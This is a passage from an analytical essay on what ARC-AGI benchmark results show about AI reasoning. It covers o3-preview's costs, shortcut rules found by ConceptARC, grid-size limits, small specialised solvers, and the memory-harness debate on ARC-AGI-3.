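The system Chollet conjectured also lacks the fast checking in step 3. He wrote that o3's "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, so the system could not test them by running them on the demonstrations, and another model had to judge them. A model can still work through a demonstration in its chain of thought, but this is slow. For a puzzle with three 10-by-10 demonstrations, writing out the answers takes about 300 tokens, if each cell is one token. A sample of 56,000 tokens then has room for fewer than 200 full checks, and six samples for about 1,100. The model could reject many rules before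 completing a check, so the real number might be several times higher, but still far below the million three-step rules in the earlier example. To reach 75.7% with so few checks, the model must have had good ideas about which rules to try.

So "massive trialling" is a poor description of the cheaper run, which Pfister and Jud mention mainly for its cost. It fits the expensive run better, but only the last 12 points depended on that run. Premise 2 holds if it means that o3-preview did not search blindly. Token counts can't show whether its ideas came from adapting to the puzzle or from having practised on similar ones, because that is a question about its training.

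Step 4 doesn't depend on how o3 worked. It concerns premise 4, whether the ability extends beyond such puzzles, and o3-preview's score can't refute it. Later evidence counts against any general claim that reasoning models need trials without penalty. In ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of the benchmark, players have to discover the rules of small interactive games by acting, and every action counts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The games are still closed worlds with fixed rules, where a wrong move does far less harm than a car accident.

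### The fall in cost

In January 2025 Ord estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, the expensive run would take about five years to become a thousand times cheaper and compete with human labour. Allowing for uncertainty, he guessed that it would take less than six years and was confident that it would take years, but it took little more than one. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, which covers results up to February 2026.

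| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| Released o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat o3-preview's best score for less than the $5 that ARC Prize paid people. The survey sets the human cost lower, at 30 to 60 cents for a minute or two at median wages, and concludes that AI remains much more expensive. But its own figure for Gemini 3 Flash is 17 cents, which is below that range.

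GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, cost about 390 times less per puzzle than o3-preview's expensive run. According to the survey, this is probably because OpenAI ran fewer attempts in parallel, rather than because the model reasons much better. o3-preview's own costs partly support this, since cutting its samples from 1,024 to six lowers the cost about 175-fold, leaving a factor of only about two to explain.

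However, o3-preview lost 12 points when it used fewer samples. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points more than o3-preview's six-sample run at less than half the price. If GPT-5.2 Pro used few samples, each one must have been right more often, which would be an improvement in the model.

These results refute the objection that scores like o3-preview's are possible only at absurd expense, and they make it less likely that such scores depend on a huge number of attempts. o3-preview itself was still inefficient, though, and the results don't show that its successors adapt to new puzzles at lower cost, because a company can shift computation from the test to training. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles needs less searching to solve another one, and the newer models had more chance than o3-preview to become familiar with ARC.

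## Whether correct answers show general abstract reasoning

ARC marks only the final grid, so a model gets full credit for a right answer whatever rule it used. Premise 3 is that o3-preview found the abstractions the puzzles call for. Melanie Mitchell questioned this in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published the day after OpenAI's announcement. She gave the example of a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play the Atari game Breakout, where the player slides a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at bricks. The network got very high scores, but it played dramatically worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It seems to have learned which move to make for each arrangement of pixels, without any concept of a paddle or a ball.

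Mitchell wanted to know whether o3 could solve variations on a puzzle, solve new puzzles that use the same concept, and apply that concept outside ARC. OpenAI never released o3-preview, so researchers have run such tests on other models, including the released o3.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

Mitchell's own group ran one of these tests (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*). They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside vs. outside" and "extend to boundary". Its designers meant it to be easy for people. The researchers asked each model to give the answer grid and state its rule in words, then rated each rule by hand as intended, unintended (the rule fits the demonstrations but misses the concept) or wrong.

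With one attempt per puzzle, the released o3 at medium effort got 77% of the grids right when given the puzzles as text. Online workers, who saw pictures, got 73%. The main comparison of the rules that o3 and people gave for their answers uses a run in which o3 could also use Python and got 76% right. In that run, about 28% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 8% of people's.

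In one puzzle, the solver must pick out a shape on a patterned background. One person's rule was to take that shape. o3's rule, in the text run without Python, was to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, cut out the smallest rectangle containing every cell of that colour, and blank out everything else in the rectangle. This rule worked on the demonstrations. The made-up grids below show where it would fail. G and Y are the background, and R is the shape.

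```
Both rules work       o3's rule fails

G Y G Y G             G Y G Y G
Y R R R Y             R R R G Y
G R G R G             R Y R Y G
Y G Y G Y             Y G Y G Y
```

On the right, the shape touches the edge, so red appears in the first column and no colour qualifies. A person would hardly notice the difference. Beger and colleagues found that o3, when given text, usually described its rules in terms of colours or single cells rather than objects. Some rules relied on the particular numbers that stood for the colours.

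The gap between o3's 28% and people's 8% may be smaller than it looks. For about 20% of people's correct answers, the researchers had no rule or couldn't tell what it meant. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human figure would also be around 28%. o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on about 54% of all the puzzles. People did so on between 53% and 67%, depending on how many of the unclear answers relied on the intended rule.

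The rule a model states may also differ from the one it used, although the researchers found that o3's stated rules for text puzzles generally matched the grids it produced. And o3-preview was a different model from o3, and its training on ARC puzzles may have made shortcuts rarer.

Shortcuts at this rate wouldn't fully explain the December result. If we discount o3-preview's cheaper run by the same 28%, its score falls from 75.7% to about 55%, still far above o1's undiscounted 32%. The discount could be larger on real ARC puzzles, since they are harder than ConceptARC's. But premise 3 would fail completely only if nearly all of the gain over o1 came from shortcuts, and the study gives no reason to think it did.

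When the puzzles were given as images, o3 got 6% of the grids right, or 29% with Python. It often misjudged the size of the grid. But it stated the intended rule in about 27% of the cases where its grid was wrong, so with images the score understated its grasp of the concepts.

### Large grids and the threshold effect

A language model given a grid as text reads it as one long line of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar (2024) suspected that the difficulty of reading grids this way explained much of the difference between o3 and earlier models.

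He sorted the public evaluation puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled above about 512 cells. o3-preview raised that limit to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, between the two limits. In the H-ARC data, people found small puzzles about as hard as large ones. o3-preview beat the average online worker on small grids but did worse than the average worker on the largest.

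Large puzzles might need more reasoning, so Bober-Irizar tried to change the size alone. He doubled every row and column of 39 puzzles that OpenAI's small o1-mini model had solved on its first try, and it solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that loss is chance, because o1-mini had failed to repeat its success on 18 of the 57 puzzles that ARC Prize recorded it solving. But chance is unlikely to explain all 31 failures. Bober-Irizar had no access to o3 and found o1 too expensive, so we don't know how much enlarging the puzzles would have lowered their scores.

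A limit of this kind can make a gradual improvement produce a sudden jump in scores. Suppose two models reason equally well, and each solves 80% of the puzzles small enough for it to read reliably and none of the larger ones. If the older model can reliably read a fifth of the puzzles and the newer one can read all of them, they score 16% and 80%.

This weakens Chollet's inference that o3's gain came from something new, because earlier models may have been getting better at reasoning while most of the grids remained too large for them. The test would then have understated their ability and overstated o3's improvement over them. Bober-Irizar didn't think this made the test worthless, since it is reasonable to expect an AGI to cope with a large grid. Tracking a thousand cells without error is also a real ability, but Chollet built the test to measure a different one.

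### Small networks that can only do ARC

Premise 4 is that the ability extends beyond puzzles of this kind. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence for that, because very small specialised networks can also get fairly high scores.

The best known is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers in the 2025 competition. It has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model. It starts with a rough answer grid and revises it up to 16 times, using an internal state that it also updates. ARC Prize (2025) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random settings and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*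 describes a small network that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

These networks can only solve grid puzzles. Yet two of them scored slightly higher than the released o3 did at low effort (41%), though not necessarily on the same puzzles. So a system can score in the forties without any general ability.

o3-preview scored much higher than that, and it was a general language model. But the reason to think its ability was broad has to come from its other results, such as its gains on science questions and on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that challenge professional mathematicians. Those gains came on questions with definite answers, so they support only a limited version of premise 4.

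### What happened on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 offered a more direct check, because its puzzles are harder but keep the same format, and people can solve them without training. Chollet had forecast that o3 would score under 30%, and the released model's best score was 6.5%. Whatever the model had learned from ARC-AGI-1, or in preparation for it, carried over poorly to the new puzzles.

Newer models then improved quickly. In December 2025, by ARC Prize's count, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% inside a program by the company Poetiq. According to The Decoder, that program has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix its mistakes. An observer objected that such a system might be useless outside ARC. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use.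 By early 2026, leading models had passed 80%.

Specialised programs soon caught up. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the top score because the 2026 competition was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set with programs that anyone can run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24%. A 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

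Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program without a neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. The program looks for short rules and uses 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Its score is twice the released o3's best, though on a different set. ARC-AGI-2 thus shares its predecessor's weakness, which is that a good score can come from either general ability or careful work on this one kind of puzzle.

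### ARC-AGI-3 and the role of memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games that are less like the original test. The player sees only a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out everything else, including the goal. Scoring compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

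*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% when the benchmark launched. By December some models had nearly perfect scores, but only in some test setups. ARC Prize uses two harnesses, its term for the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

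The table combines figures from ARC Prize, Faisal and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

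OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. OpenAI had kept the model's reasoning from move to move, while the official harness discarded it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

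A common setup is useful for ranking models, but a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra's results at different effort levels suggest that memory was the main obstacle. Its score under the Standard harness rises from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while its score with the adapter stays between 98% and 100%.

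GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol under the same Standard harness, so the model must have improved a great deal, and the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is overstated. But the surrounding software can also greatly raise an older model's score. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. They report 95.35% on the public games, where the model had officially scored 13.33%. ARC Prize has not verified their result, and they ran the games with weaker scores a second time at a higher setting and kept the better score.

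ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, it noted the direction a hub faced and the length of each attached mechanism. This is closer to the kind of concept Mitchell was asking about than "the colour missing from the first row" is. The model also used the shorthand to plan its actions, so the shorthand is better evidence of how the model worked than a rule stated alongside an answer.

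In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called this a vindication of his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where someone can verify the answer.

### Gaps that opened and gaps that closed

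ARC Prize made a similar distinction in its December 2025 review. It wrote that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", which means some ability to handle new problems. It also wrote that they could reliably automate a task, provided that the model already knew enough about the subject and the task gave a signal showing whether an attempt had worked. It argued that people's reasoning is not tied to their knowledge in this way, and said that AGI had not yet arrived.

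According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet brought forward his forecast for AGI after the GPT-6 Astra result, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted.

The history of the three tests can support a sceptical reading or a hopeful one.

| Test | Released | Early score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3-preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 6.5% (released o3, June 2025) | above 80% (early 2026) |
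| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

A sceptic will point to the early scores on each new test. Each time models had mastered one test, they did badly on the next, even though untrained people could do both. In early 2026, some models solved four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but none scored even 1% on the new games. The official harness partly explains the low scores on the games, but it doesn't explain the drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. If o3's ability had been general, its score should not have fallen so much on the second test.

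The gap lasted about five years on the first test, one year on the second and less than six months on the third. A more hopeful reader may therefore see o3-preview as an early example of a method that kept improving. But AI companies now report ARC scores when they release models, which gives them a reason to prepare for the tests, and this may have shortened the gaps. Results outside ARC avoid that problem. Faisal writes that ARC Prize's organisers connected the 2026 results with new mathematical proofs, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and saw the same mix of planning, memory, exploration and choice of goals in both.

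Both readings can be true because they are about different things. The early scores are evidence against a broad ability in o3 itself, while the later ones are evidence about what its successors could learn to do. The abilities of reasoning models clearly did spread, since proofs are very different from coloured grids. But mathematics also meets ARC Prize's two conditions especially well, because the models know a great deal of it and a computer can check a proof.

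ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many people would find it hard to have a new idea on demand, so this may be a harder standard than Chollet's own criterion for AGI, which concerns only tasks that people find easy.
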